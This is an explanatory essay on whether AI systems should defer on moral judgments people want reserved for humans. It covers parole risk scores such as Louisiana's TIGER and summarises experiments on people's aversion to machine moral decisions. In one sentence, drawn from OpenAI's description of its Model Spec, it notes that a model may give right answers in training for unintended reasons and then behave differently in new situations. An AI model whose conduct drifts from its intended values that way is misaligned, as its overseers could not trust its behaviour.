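# When AI systems should defer on moral judgments that people want reserved for humans

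## What does it mean to reserve a moral judgment for humans?

Moral judgments concern what someone ought to do, or how people ought to treat someone, where harm, fairness or rights are at stake. Parole boards, doctors and army officers make them at work, and everyone makes them at home. Computer programs can now produce them too. Many people object to that, and many also ask chatbots for moral advice. A *reserved judgment* is one that people want a human to make, or that the law requires a human to make, regardless of what a machine could do. The term covers quite different arrangements, which a parole hearing can illustrate.

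Suppose a prisoner halfway through a twenty-year sentence applies for early release. A board of people might read the file, listen to the prisoner and the victims, and vote. A program might instead compute a risk score from the file, and release would depend on that score alone. Or the program might send the score to the board, which would read it along with everything else before voting.

Virginia has written the advisory arrangement into law. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a judge or other responsible official to make every decision about detention, sentencing or parole. A tool may recommend or predict, and its use is open to legal challenge. The statute requires a human decision-maker's "involvement" but does not specify how thorough that involvement must be.

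Louisiana went the other way. Its prison officials began using a risk score called TIGER in the parole process in 2018, as one factor among several. A 2024 law then made a low-risk score a condition of getting a hearing at all. In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica described two men with similar records and the same moderate score. Alonzo Allen came before the board in 2021, when a moderate score did not rule out a hearing. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, the warden praised Allen's efforts, and the board voted unanimously for release. Calvin Alexander, nearly blind and seventy years old, was preparing for a hearing when he received a letter saying the new law had made him ineligible, so the board had no chance to question his score.

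### Deciders and advisers, decisions and verdicts

A system is an *adviser* if its output goes to a human who decides, and a *decider* if its output takes effect by itself. Before 2024 TIGER was an adviser. It is now a decider for prisoners with moderate or high scores, though the board still votes on those with low scores, as ProPublica noted in a later follow-up. Louisiana's lawmakers chose the rule that TIGER applies, but no human weighed Alexander's case under that rule.

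The line between advising and deciding can also blur without any change in the law. Some Louisiana board members refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high score even when the score was officially advisory and they were free to do otherwise, so in practice the score decided those cases.

A related distinction is between two kinds of output, moral decisions and moral verdicts. A *moral decision* is a choice that settles what happens to someone where harm, fairness or rights are at stake. A *moral verdict* is a stated answer to a moral question, such as "you should keep the promise", and it settles nothing until someone acts on it. (A jury's verdict, by contrast, does settle something.) According to Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher J. L. Austin drew a similar line between kinds of speech, separating the delivery of a finding from "a decision that something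 is to be so". Austin's lists do not match the present distinction neatly, and Searle complained that the classes overlap. "Acquit" appears among the findings and "advise" among the decisions, so the verb is a poor guide to whether an output is a decision or a verdict.

Two of Searle's own criteria help more. The first is direction of fit. Suppose a shopper buys things from a list while a detective writes down whatever goes into the cart. If the detective's list is wrong, he can correct it by crossing out a word, but if the shopper comes home with pork chops instead of bacon, editing the list does not help. A mistaken verdict is like the detective's error, at least until someone acts on it, while a mistaken decision is like the shopper's because it has already changed something beyond the record. The second criterion is institutional position. Anyone can state that it is raining, but only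 someone who holds a particular office can pronounce a person guilty. A chatbot that writes "parole granted" therefore does not release anyone. TIGER's score can prevent a hearing because a legislature gave it that power, which did not require any improvement in the program.

### Two senses of deference

The word "defer" also needs care, because writers on AI use it in two opposite directions.

Engineers say a system "defers" when it hands a case to a person. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), a model either gives a prediction for each case or outputs PASS, which sends the case to an outside decision-maker. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a learned classifier to predict the answer and a learned rejector to choose whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. The aim is for the classifier and expert together to perform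 better than either alone, so a well-trained rejector passes along the cases where the expert will probably do better.

People may want a parole board to decide a case even when a program would make fewer mistakes, because they think the judgment belongs to the board. An AI system *defers* when it leaves the judgment to a person entitled to make it, whether or not it also offers considerations. Accuracy can be a reason to defer, but it is not part of what deferring means.

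Philosophers mostly worry about the opposite direction, in which a person adopts someone else's moral view. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and asked why relying on it seems worse than relying on the map. Howell defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of someone's believing it. If a friend's advice leads you to see the reason for yourself, you are not deferring, because the advice no longer sustains your belief. In an example from *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie asks Maggie only for her position on vegetarianism, not for the arguments, and adopts it. A person shows *moral deference* when they adopt a moral view because an adviser holds it, not because they see the reasons for it. If the adviser is a chatbot, it need only state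 the view to count as holding it.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, illustrate the alternative to deference with a bicycle. A friend tells you not to buy the mountain bike you want. You have no particular reason to trust the friend's taste in bikes, so the advice alone carries little weight. Then the friend reminds you that you only want to ride five flat, paved miles to work. You change your mind because you can see the point yourself, and you could have seen it even if someone you distrust had made it. A person may also be moved partly by the argument and partly by who made it, which philosophers call partial deference. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends something of this kind for expert systems in general, with their output counting as one reason among others and not replacing the user's own judgment.

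Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks best. He also distinguishes moral deference from deference about facts. Someone who gives up meat on the word of an expert in animal pain may be deferring only about the biology. Asking a priest how to weigh values one already has, such as honesty against honoring one's parents, is closer to true moral deference. Howell is most troubled when a person adopts a new value from the priest. A chatbot user might do any of these, and the transcript alone might not show which.

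### Language models and the answers open to them

Today's chatbots run on *language models*, programs that produce text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems learn patterns from very large collections of data. Information passes through layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes a mistake in training. Programmers do not write the answers or a moral code into the model line by line, but a model trained on enough human writing picks up a great deal of moral talk, much of it contradictory.

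Developers then train the model further toward the behavior they want. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a "constitution" describing the values it intends them to have. The company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate material that can train later models, including example responses that fit the document and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly describes the intended behavior of the models behind ChatGPT.

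Both companies think such documents would still be needed however intelligent models became. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that models often face questions with no moral answer that everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. Somebody has to choose what the training rewards, so a model's moral verdict reflects the choices of the company that trained it as well as the text it learned from. It may not match those choices perfectly, and both companies say that their models can depart from the written description. One cause OpenAI mentions is that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

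Now imagine that a member of the parole board, on the evening before the vote, asks a chatbot whether the prisoner deserves release. The model could take any of three courses:

- **Refuse:** it declines to engage with the moral question at all.
- **Defer:** it leaves the judgment to the board member, perhaps after setting out what speaks for and against release.
- **Give reasons:** it states a verdict and explains the grounds, so that the board member can check them.

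Refusing and deferring both withhold a verdict, but a model that defers can still help a person think through the question. Describing the options does not settle which one a model ought to choose, or when.

### Judging by outcomes and judging by rules

Much of the research on moral advice uses a small set of invented dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man onto the track, which will kill him and stop the trolley. Someone who makes a *utilitarian judgment* chooses the option with the best total outcome, which here means pushing the man, because one death is better than five. Someone who makes a *rule-based judgment*, which philosophers call deontological, considers some acts wrong even when they would lead to a better total outcome. Killing a man by using his body to stop a trolley is a standard candidate for such an act.

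The labels apply to answers, and one should be cautious about applying them to people. Someone who would push the man may have no general theory of ethics, and a committed utilitarian may refuse to push because they doubt it would work. The two ways of judging agree in most of daily life, but they can disagree about parole. A utilitarian judgment weighs the crimes that continued imprisonment might prevent against the years it takes from the prisoner and the family. A rule-based judgment may depend on whether the state owes a hearing to someone who did everything it asked, whatever the statistics predict.

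Landes and colleagues point out that few people will ever have to choose whom to sacrifice, while nearly everyone has to choose between their own interest and someone else's, even over something as small as the last slice of pizza. Results from trolley cases may not carry over to the questions people actually ask a chatbot.

### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence about what people want comes from *vignette experiments*, in which participants read and rate short invented cases that differ in one feature. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) used the parole case. Some participants read that a supercomputer called CompNet makes the decisions, and others read that a state committee does. All of them then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the decider they read about was appropriate, that it should make the decisions, and that someone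 should forbid it from making them. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for permissibility.

Each participant read a randomly chosen version. With enough participants, the two groups will therefore be alike on average in age, politics, trust in computers and everything else, so a clear difference in their ratings must come from the text. It is harder to tell which part of the text caused it. The committee in the parole vignette consists of legal and mental health experts and community representatives. CompNet does calculations and makes decisions for government agencies, but the vignette doesn't mention whether it knows anything about parole. A reader might prefer the committee because of its expertise, not because its members are human. Participants also answer quickly, for a few cents, about a fictional prisoner.

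To express how large a difference is, psychologists often use *Cohen's d*. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

d = (average for the human − average for the machine) / standard deviation

Suppose the committee's average rating is 3.5, the computer's is 3.0, and the standard deviation is 1. Then d is 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of those who read about the committee would rate it above the computer's average. With no difference the figure would be 50 percent, and with a d of 1 it would be about 84 percent. Bigman and Gray planned for a d of 0.5 and calculated that they needed 105 people per group for a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

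A large d can occur even when most people approve of the machine. For example, average ratings of 4.8 and 4.3 both indicate strong approval, but they could produce a large d if the spread is narrow. The size of d also doesn't explain why the ratings differ.

*Mediation analysis* tries to get at the why. Suppose researchers suspect that people mark the computer down because it seems unable to feel. They ask each participant how far the decider can feel fear, compassion and so on, which psychologists call its *perceived experience*, and then split the total difference in permissibility into two parts:

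total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here *a* is how much lower the computer scores on feeling than the committee, and *b* is how much permissibility rises with each extra point of feeling among people who read the same version. If the computer scores 2 points lower on feeling, and each point goes with 0.3 points of permissibility, the indirect effect is the product, 0.6 points. If the total difference in permissibility is 1 point, the remaining 0.4 is the direct effect, which feeling does not account for. To check whether the indirect effect could be due to chance, researchers redraw their sample at random thousands of times (5,000 in Bigman and Gray's case) and see how much the product varies.

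The estimate of *b*, the effect of opinions about the computer's feelings on disapproval, is the least secure part of the analysis. The experiment randomly assigned who read about the computer, but not what they believed about its feelings. A reader who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it as less compassionate for that reason, so the disapproval would cause the rating. Another belief, such as that no one would answer for the computer's mistakes, may also lower both compassion and approval ratings. A significant mediation result shows that the data fit the suspected explanation, but they may fit a rival equally well. A stronger test varies the suspected cause directly, by telling some readers that the machine can feel and others that it cannot.

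### From what people think to what is right

Even a flawless experiment of this kind would establish only what people think. If nearly everyone objected to CompNet, we would still need a reason to give that objection weight before concluding that CompNet ought not to decide. Perhaps people have a right to choose who judges them, or perhaps they are objecting to a real defect in the machine. Such claims may well be true, but they need arguments that a survey cannot supply. Bigman and Gray leave open whether the fear of autonomous machines is misplaced. They study it partly because even misplaced aversions shape policy, and they give the aversion to vaccines as an example.

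Even if the people of Louisiana came to feel entirely comfortable with TIGER, Calvin Alexander's complaint that nothing he did in prison could change his score would be just as strong.

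## How strongly do people object to machines making moral decisions?

Participants who read about CompNet, the parole supercomputer, objected strongly. They rated it 1.80 on average on the 1-to-5 permissibility scale, where 3 is neutral, while those who read about the state committee rated the committee 3.42. The effect size (d = 1.61) was about three times the medium effect that Bigman and Gray had planned for. Parole was one of four settings in their 2018 paper, and people preferred human decision-makers in all four.

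### Driving, parole, surgery and war

The driving study gave about 240 people very little to read. All of them read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make those decisions in a new car model, and the other half read that an autonomous computer program would.

In the surgery vignette, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably never walk again. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 percent chance of killing him. The operation can't wait, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the military vignette, a drone over Baghdad spots a man in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which misses the man and kills four children on their way to school.

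Average permissibility came out as follows:

| Decision | Machine | Human | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

The first two rows have almost the same d but reflect very different opinions. The driving program scored 2.80, barely below neutral, and the gap is wide mostly because people accept human drivers without question. CompNet scored 1.80 for parole, which is a clear rejection. Dr. Jones, a human, scored only 2.81 after the failed operation, about the same as the driving program, so some of what people disliked in that story had nothing to do with machines.

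In the study of a failed surgery and the first drone study, participants also read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had a great capacity for it, which biased the comparison against the machine. Bigman and Gray therefore reran the drone study without those descriptions. The gap narrowed only a little, with CompNet at 1.65 and Colonel Jones at 2.77.

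### When the machine gets it right

People still objected to a machine making the decision after learning that it had turned out well, which suggests that they don't object only because they expect machines to decide badly. Bigman and Gray first tested this with the drone scenario. Some participants read that the missile killed the children, and others that it killed the terrorist and caused minor injuries to a few civilians. The better outcome raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08, with no detectable difference between the increases for Colonel Jones and CompNet. Across both outcomes, the colonel averaged 3.53 and the computer 1.90.

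Not everyone would consider an outcome with injured civilians good, so the researchers returned to Jason's case. In the new version, the operation succeeds and he regains control of his body. HealthComp still scored 0.72 points lower than Dr. Jones (last row of the table), compared with 0.90 points lower when Jason died.

One success is weak evidence that a decision-maker is competent, though, and a reader may well think that HealthComp got lucky. To test whether people are worried about competence, researchers have to tell them how often the machine is right.

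### What reduced the objection

In one half of Bigman and Gray's ninth study, 201 people chose whether a doctor or a machine should decide about a patient's operation. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent chose the machine, compared with 72 percent when the machine's success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was 75 percent.

That looks like the end of the objection for most people. But in the other half of the study about 400 participants each read about a single decider, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent, and rated it on the usual scale. Here the success rate made no detectable difference. HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr. Jones 2.94. Even the 95 percent machine, at 2.63, came out below the 75 percent doctor, although that last difference could be due to chance. (The paper gives the decider's share of the variation in these ratings as 0.34. This must be a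 misprint, since the other figures imply about 0.03.)

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see only one. Christopher Hsee and colleagues, whose 1999 review Bigman and Gray cite, argued that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. This may explain why the same number mattered so much in one format and not at all in the other. Few people know whether 95 percent is a good rate for decisions about risky spinal surgery. Next to 75 percent it is obviously better, and people can see that they are choosing between a bad result for one child in twenty and for one in four.

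This explanation can't be complete, because the participants who rated a single decider had also read that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average, so they could make a comparison, though nothing prompted them to. The two groups also answered different questions. The first group chose between two deciders, while the second rated how permissible it was for a single decider to make the decision. Someone could choose the machine over a worse doctor and still think that hospitals should not hand such decisions to machines. Because the format and the question changed together, we can't tell from the study which of them mattered.

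The side-by-side result is the better guide to the reaction of a legislature comparing TIGER with a parole board, and the other result to the reaction of someone like Calvin Alexander, who got a letter about only one of them. Even in the side-by-side choice, 28 percent stayed with Dr. Jones despite a failure rate five times as high.

The other change that seemed to help was making the machine an adviser. Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three arrangements for Jason's case. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. So most people saw some use for the machine, while a third wanted it to have no part in the decision at all. Bigman and Gray themselves advise caution about this small study. It had no option in which a second doctor advised Dr. Jones, and people may have wanted a second opinion from anyone. (A third attempt,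 giving HealthComp an emotional voice, did not raise its overall rating.)

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, did compare human and AI recommendations. Their eight experiments, with 5,837 participants, mostly concerned an unconscious patient. People approved less of withdrawing life support when the decision came from an AI doctor than when it came from a human doctor, whether the AI made the final decision or only recommended it. The two findings are compatible, because people may like a doctor to have a machine's input and still think worse of a grave recommendation that comes from a machine.

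### Has the objection shrunk since 2018?

Bigman and Gray's participants were online workers in the United States and Canada who judged hypothetical supercomputers in cases where a stranger's life or liberty was at stake. The researchers wondered whether parents would answer differently about their own child, and whether people in Japan might object less because they are more used to robots. In an extra study, people often chose a machine over a human to make a medical decision. The researchers found the results "somewhat ambiguous" and put them in the supplement so they would not go unreported. These results are a reason not to treat the objection as universal, even among the people they sampled.

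The closest recent test comes from China. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, adapted the permissibility scale for two experiments about a car that has been rear-ended. The decider is either Mr. Y, an experienced driver who has never had an accident, or a self-driving system that drives as well as he does. In the first experiment, the car will run over two pedestrians unless it swerves and runs over one. Participants rated the decider before and after learning what it did. Across both ratings, the AI averaged 2.72 and Mr. Y averaged 3.52.

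In the second experiment, swerving sends the car off a cliff and kills the driver. Before learning the outcome, participants rated the AI 2.27 and Mr. Y 4.00, a gap of 1.73 points. The gap was 1.53 in Bigman and Gray's driving study seven years earlier. More than half of the participants said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles, so their answers are hard to attribute to unfamiliarity.

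Learning the outcome narrowed the gap between Mr. Y and the AI to 0.85, mainly because people rated Mr. Y lower when he saved himself and let the two pedestrians die. They had trusted him more than the AI beforehand, but his rating fell from 4.03 to 2.92, close to the 2.77 the AI received for the same choice.

None of this suggests that the objection has faded as AI has improved, but it isn't good evidence that the objection has stayed constant either, because the country, the story and the description of the machine all differ from those of 2018. The average gap went from 0.8 to 1.3 points between Dong and colleagues' two experiments, so a real change of half a point since 2018 could easily go unnoticed. A proper test would give the 2018 vignettes, word for word, to a similar sample today. Naming a system that participants actually use would also help, because someone who talks to a chatbot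 every day might judge it differently from CompNet.

The pattern looks similar in Europe. The life-support experiments took place in Finland, Czechia and Great Britain, according to the University of Turku's announcement, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*. Direct comparisons between countries are rarer, and most concern a different question.

### Judging what the machine did

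Bigman and Gray asked who should be allowed to make moral decisions. In related studies, a machine is already in charge and people judge whether it acted well. The preference for humans is less consistent in these studies.

Much of this work uses trolley cases. Researchers usually use the name "trolley dilemma" for the case in which flipping a switch sends a trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. The footbridge dilemma is the harsher version, in which someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave the trolley dilemma to 195 undergraduates. Some read about a railway worker and others about an AI program, and the worker or program either flipped the switch or left it alone. On a 100-point scale, the students rated the AI's behavior as less moral than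 the worker's (53.1 against 61.7) and blamed the AI more (44.0 against 31.6), whichever option it took. But they did not rate its behavior as less permissible or more wrong.

In the footbridge dilemma, however, there was no detectable difference between the students' judgments of the human and the AI. On average, they rated the morality of pushing the man at 37.5 and of not pushing him at 63.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing someone to his death provokes an emotional reaction strong enough to dominate the judgment. The vignette may also have contributed, since an artificial intelligence program pushing a man off a bridge is hard to picture.

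These results do not contradict Bigman and Gray's, even though both teams used the word "permissible". Zhang's students rated an act, and someone can think that the program should not have controlled the switch but that, given that it did, flipping the switch was acceptable.

Other experiments found that people hold machines to a different standard, which does not necessarily mean they object to machines making moral decisions. In three studies reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz described an agent who could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz studied the same question in Japan in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021). In their vignette, a train without brakes is about to kill four people in a coal mine,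 and a repairman or repair robot could use a switch to divert it toward one miner.

Some Japanese participants rejected the question, saying, for instance, that it was just a robot or that its designers were to blame. Only 16.3 percent of those who read about the robot did this, compared with 32 percent in earlier American studies, which fits the idea that people in Japan are more willing to treat robots as moral agents. The pattern of blame was much the same in both countries, however, and people blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. Few studies have yet compared countries this way. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), which covers the United States, Japan and Germany, cites the mine experiments as another early example.

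People seem to want machines to consider more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) describes rescue dilemmas in which every option saves somebody. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent accident victim than of one that saved two people who were to blame for the accident.

### Is it about morality, or about anything important?

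Every decision in Bigman and Gray's paper was both moral and important. They acknowledge that they did not test any non-moral decisions and that people might have the same aversion to machines making those. For example, people might be just as unhappy to have a computer decide whether two large companies should merge. If so, their objection would be to machines making any important decision, and would not be specific to morality.

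The life-support experiments show that neither the stakes nor the moral character of a decision is enough, taken alone, to predict whether people will mind a machine making it. The patient's life is at stake whether doctors withdraw life support or continue it, yet Laakasuo and colleagues found lower approval for the AI than for the human only when life support was withdrawn. One possible reason is that doctors can later reverse a decision to continue treatment, while a withdrawal is final. But the difference also disappeared in cases of active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection at the patient's own request, which is also final. In those cases, the patient had made the choice and the AI was carrying it out.

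*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), a study of business ethics, found something similar. It separated making moral rules from enforcing them. In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wants to pay its workers fairly and keep forced labor out of its supply chain, although being strict would cut its profits. Some read that the company had already committed to outside standards and needed someone to apply them, while others read that it had no standards yet and needed someone to define them. Participants then rated whether an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (entirely Everett) to 100 (entirely the AI).

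The average was 34.5 for defining the standards and 46.9 for applying them. Respondents, surveyed when AI was already part of ordinary life, clearly preferred the human for defining the standards. Given how widely the answers varied, they had no clear preference for who should apply them. Both jobs concern the treatment of workers, so a general objection to machines in moral matters should have shown up in both.

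In the earlier experiments in the same paper, where each participant read about only one enforcer, people even responded slightly more favorably to AI enforcers than to human ones. In the fourth experiment (601 participants), those who read about a shoe company whose factories an AI monitored were slightly more willing to buy its shoes than those who read about a human monitor (4.85 against 4.53 on a 7-point scale). The difference was about as large when participants read that the monitor, whether human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines.

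Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to motives, because people think a human enforcer may gain from ignoring violations. When participants in the fifth experiment explained their answers, 35 percent of those considering enforcement mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of those considering setting standards. The vignettes favored that answer by pointing out that the company could make money by cheating. The AI might have had no advantage in a story where the enforcer had no temptation to cheat. The experiments show that people accept machines in some moral roles, but they included no weighty decision without a moral side, so they don't show how people feel about machines in nonmoral roles.

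Among participants considering who should set the standards, 52 percent said that moral decisions need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex. Bigman and Gray's parole vignette may have encouraged this view, since participants read before rating CompNet that parole decisions involve the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony.

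## Do people object because machines cannot feel?

Bigman and Gray expected people to object to machines making moral decisions, partly because people see machines as lacking emotion. They reasoned that people believe a moral decision takes a complete mind, one that can both think and feel, and that machines think a little and feel almost nothing. Anyone who holds both beliefs will conclude that machines are unfit to make moral decisions, even if a particular decision turns out well.

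### Thinking and feeling

The idea that people see minds in this way comes from a 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants looked at pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and rated abilities such as feeling afraid. Their answers varied along two dimensions, perceived experience and *perceived agency*. Perceived agency is how far people think something can reason, plan and act on its intentions.

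*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports that people rate a typical human high on both agency and experience, a dog high on experience but not on agency, and a robot moderate on agency and low on experience. But two dimensions may be too few, since Malle found evidence for three: emotional abilities, social and moral abilities, and abilities for dealing with reality.

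Psychologists usually connect agency with responsibility and experience with the capacity to be wronged. A baby, for example, can be wronged but can hardly be held responsible for wronging someone else. So it isn't obvious why members of a parole board would need to be able to feel. Bigman and Gray suggest that the reason is empathy. They cite Hume, who thought moral judgment required sentiment, and decades of psychological research that links emotion to moral judgment. They suspect that ordinary people have noticed this link too.

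Participants' views of machines matched the theory. In the parole study, they rated six abilities related to thinking (agency) and six related to feeling (experience), from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). CompNet averaged 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee averaged 3.88 and 3.70. In the other studies, machines scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for agency and between 1.1 and 1.3 for experience. Experience ratings were just as low when the story did not mention compassion, so people seem to have held this view before reading it.

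### How much of the objection the ratings account for

Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to split each gap in permissibility into a part explained by agency, a part explained by experience, and a remainder. The table gives the results in points on the five-point permissibility scale. They counted the step from human to machine as two units, so the figures here are double their coefficients. Figures in parentheses could be due to chance.

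| Study | Total gap | Through agency | Through experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Surgery, child dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | (−0.32) |
| Drone strike, children die | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | (0.22) |
| Same, compassion not mentioned | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | (0.16) |
| Drone strike, both outcomes | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | (0.36) | (−0.30) |

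Experience accounts for more of the objection than agency does in the failed surgery and in all three drone studies. The parole study reports agency accounting for over four times as much as experience, but those two figures are probably swapped. In every other study the estimate for experience has the larger margin of error, partly because people who read the same version disagree less about experience, which makes its link with permissibility harder to measure. In the parole study the printed error for experience is less than a third of the one for agency, and less than half of what the spread of the ratings implies. If Bigman and Gray accidentally swapped the labels, the errors make sense, and experience accounts for more than agency does in the parole study too.

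When the surgery succeeded, Bigman and Gray detected no effect through experience. But the estimate was 0.36 points, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to 0.94, so the result does not show that feeling stops mattering when the outcome is good.

None of this is strong evidence that a machine's lack of feeling *causes* the objection. Disapproval may have lowered the ratings of mind, especially in the surgery and drone studies, where participants said whether the machine should decide before they rated its mind. These ratings also depended on how the story ended. Across Colonel Jones and CompNet, the average was 2.89 when the missile killed the terrorist and 2.56 when it killed the children. Killing the terrorist might suggest better planning, but people may also just have given higher ratings to a decider whose decision they liked.

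The estimates for feeling also mostly measure whether people prefer a colonel who seems to feel more, because almost everyone in the larger drone study gave CompNet the lowest possible rating for experience and nearly all the disagreement was about Colonel Jones. Applying these estimates to a computer requires assuming that the same preference would hold.

### Changing the mind in the story

Bigman and Gray also directly varied how the decider's mind was described. In an experiment with 485 people, Colonel Jones decides about a risky drone strike. Some participants read that he was high in agency and others that he was low, and his capacity for experience was varied in the same way. Participants found it more permissible for him to make the decision when he was high in agency (3.27, compared with 2.71 when low) and when he was high in experience (3.24, compared with 2.76).

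So both dimensions affect whom people will accept as a decision-maker, at least among humans. But an unfeeling colonel lost only about half a point, while CompNet trailed Colonel Jones by 1.6 points in the study this one was modeled on. Either something besides feeling separates the computer from the colonel, or readers assumed a human officer must feel something, whatever the description said.

Their eighth study tried the same thing with a machine. All 240 participants read about Jason's operation and then heard a recording of HealthComp. Some heard a flat computer voice say it had no emotions, while the others heard an expressive voice say it could feel them. Perceived experience was higher with the expressive voice (1.95 versus 1.14), but permissibility was only slightly higher (2.43 versus 2.29), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

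Bigman and Gray think that two effects canceled out. In their analysis, the increases in perceived agency and experience together added about 0.56 points, while something else about the expressive voice took away 0.42. They suggest that this decrease came from the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel around a machine that is almost human. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that machines that seem to feel might cause this unease in particular because people expect machines to compute and plan, but consider the ability to feel a defining feature of humanity. In a possibly related finding from *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, participants rated how moral several pictured agents seemed, and the human came first and a robot called "Ishiguro" came last. The robot is presumably named after the roboticist who builds very humanlike androids.

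The effect may also have been too small to detect. HealthComp's 1.95 is still far below the 3.96 that Dr. Jones scored for experience in the failed-surgery study. Judging by that study, each point of experience corresponds to about 0.26 points of permissibility (0.74 divided by a gap of 2.84). At that rate, the voice should have raised HealthComp's permissibility by only about 0.2 points through experience, and a study of this size would miss an effect that small more than half the time. The null result doesn't support the theory, but it is only weak evidence against it.

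Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, varied a machine's agency and experience separately. Their 625 British participants read nine short stories about Alice, who in one of them swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. Alice was either a human or a machine, and the researchers described the machine as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. The researchers then estimated how the ratings fit together:

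wrongness = constant + (b₁ × harm) + (b₂ × intention) + (b₃ × harm × intention)

Harm generally counted for more when Alice was a machine, and intention counted for more when Alice was human. Describing the machine as high in agency brought the two patterns closer together. With harm, intention and wrongness all on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated wrongness of an accident that does the greatest possible harm with no intention is 0.37 for a human, 0.41 for a machine with high agency and 0.58 for a machine with low agency. Describing the machine as able to feel had no effect that held up in both statistical models.

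This is the best causal evidence that agency matters more than feeling, but it concerns how people judge a machine's actions, not whether they think it should make the decisions. The measure of agency also included the ability to tell right from wrong. Bigman and Gray did not ask about that ability, and it might belong to Malle's social and moral factor. People may have responded more to the idea that the machine had some moral sense than to its ability to plan.

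*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* found a similar division in one-round games that people played with bots for money. Describing a bot as having feelings affected how generously people treated it, while describing its agency affected how much they trusted it. Letting a machine decide about parole seems closer to trusting it than to being generous to it, which again suggests that people's objections have more to do with agency than with feeling.

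### The expectation of cold calculation

People may also object to how they expect a machine to decide. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) found that consumers think algorithms are more likely than humans to maximize some measured outcome. Consumers object to that strategy when a choice trades one moral value against another.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants each read advice from two advisers, either both human or both AI. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. Another was whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one person. Utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater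 good, and rule-based advisers said that killing people is just wrong.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones and blamed people more for following AI advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less than rule-based ones when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as with the baby, but more when the death was a side effect, as with the gas. In the side-effect case, about 70 percent of participants favored the sacrifice themselves. After Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, they trusted the rule-based adviser slightly more in both kinds of dilemma.

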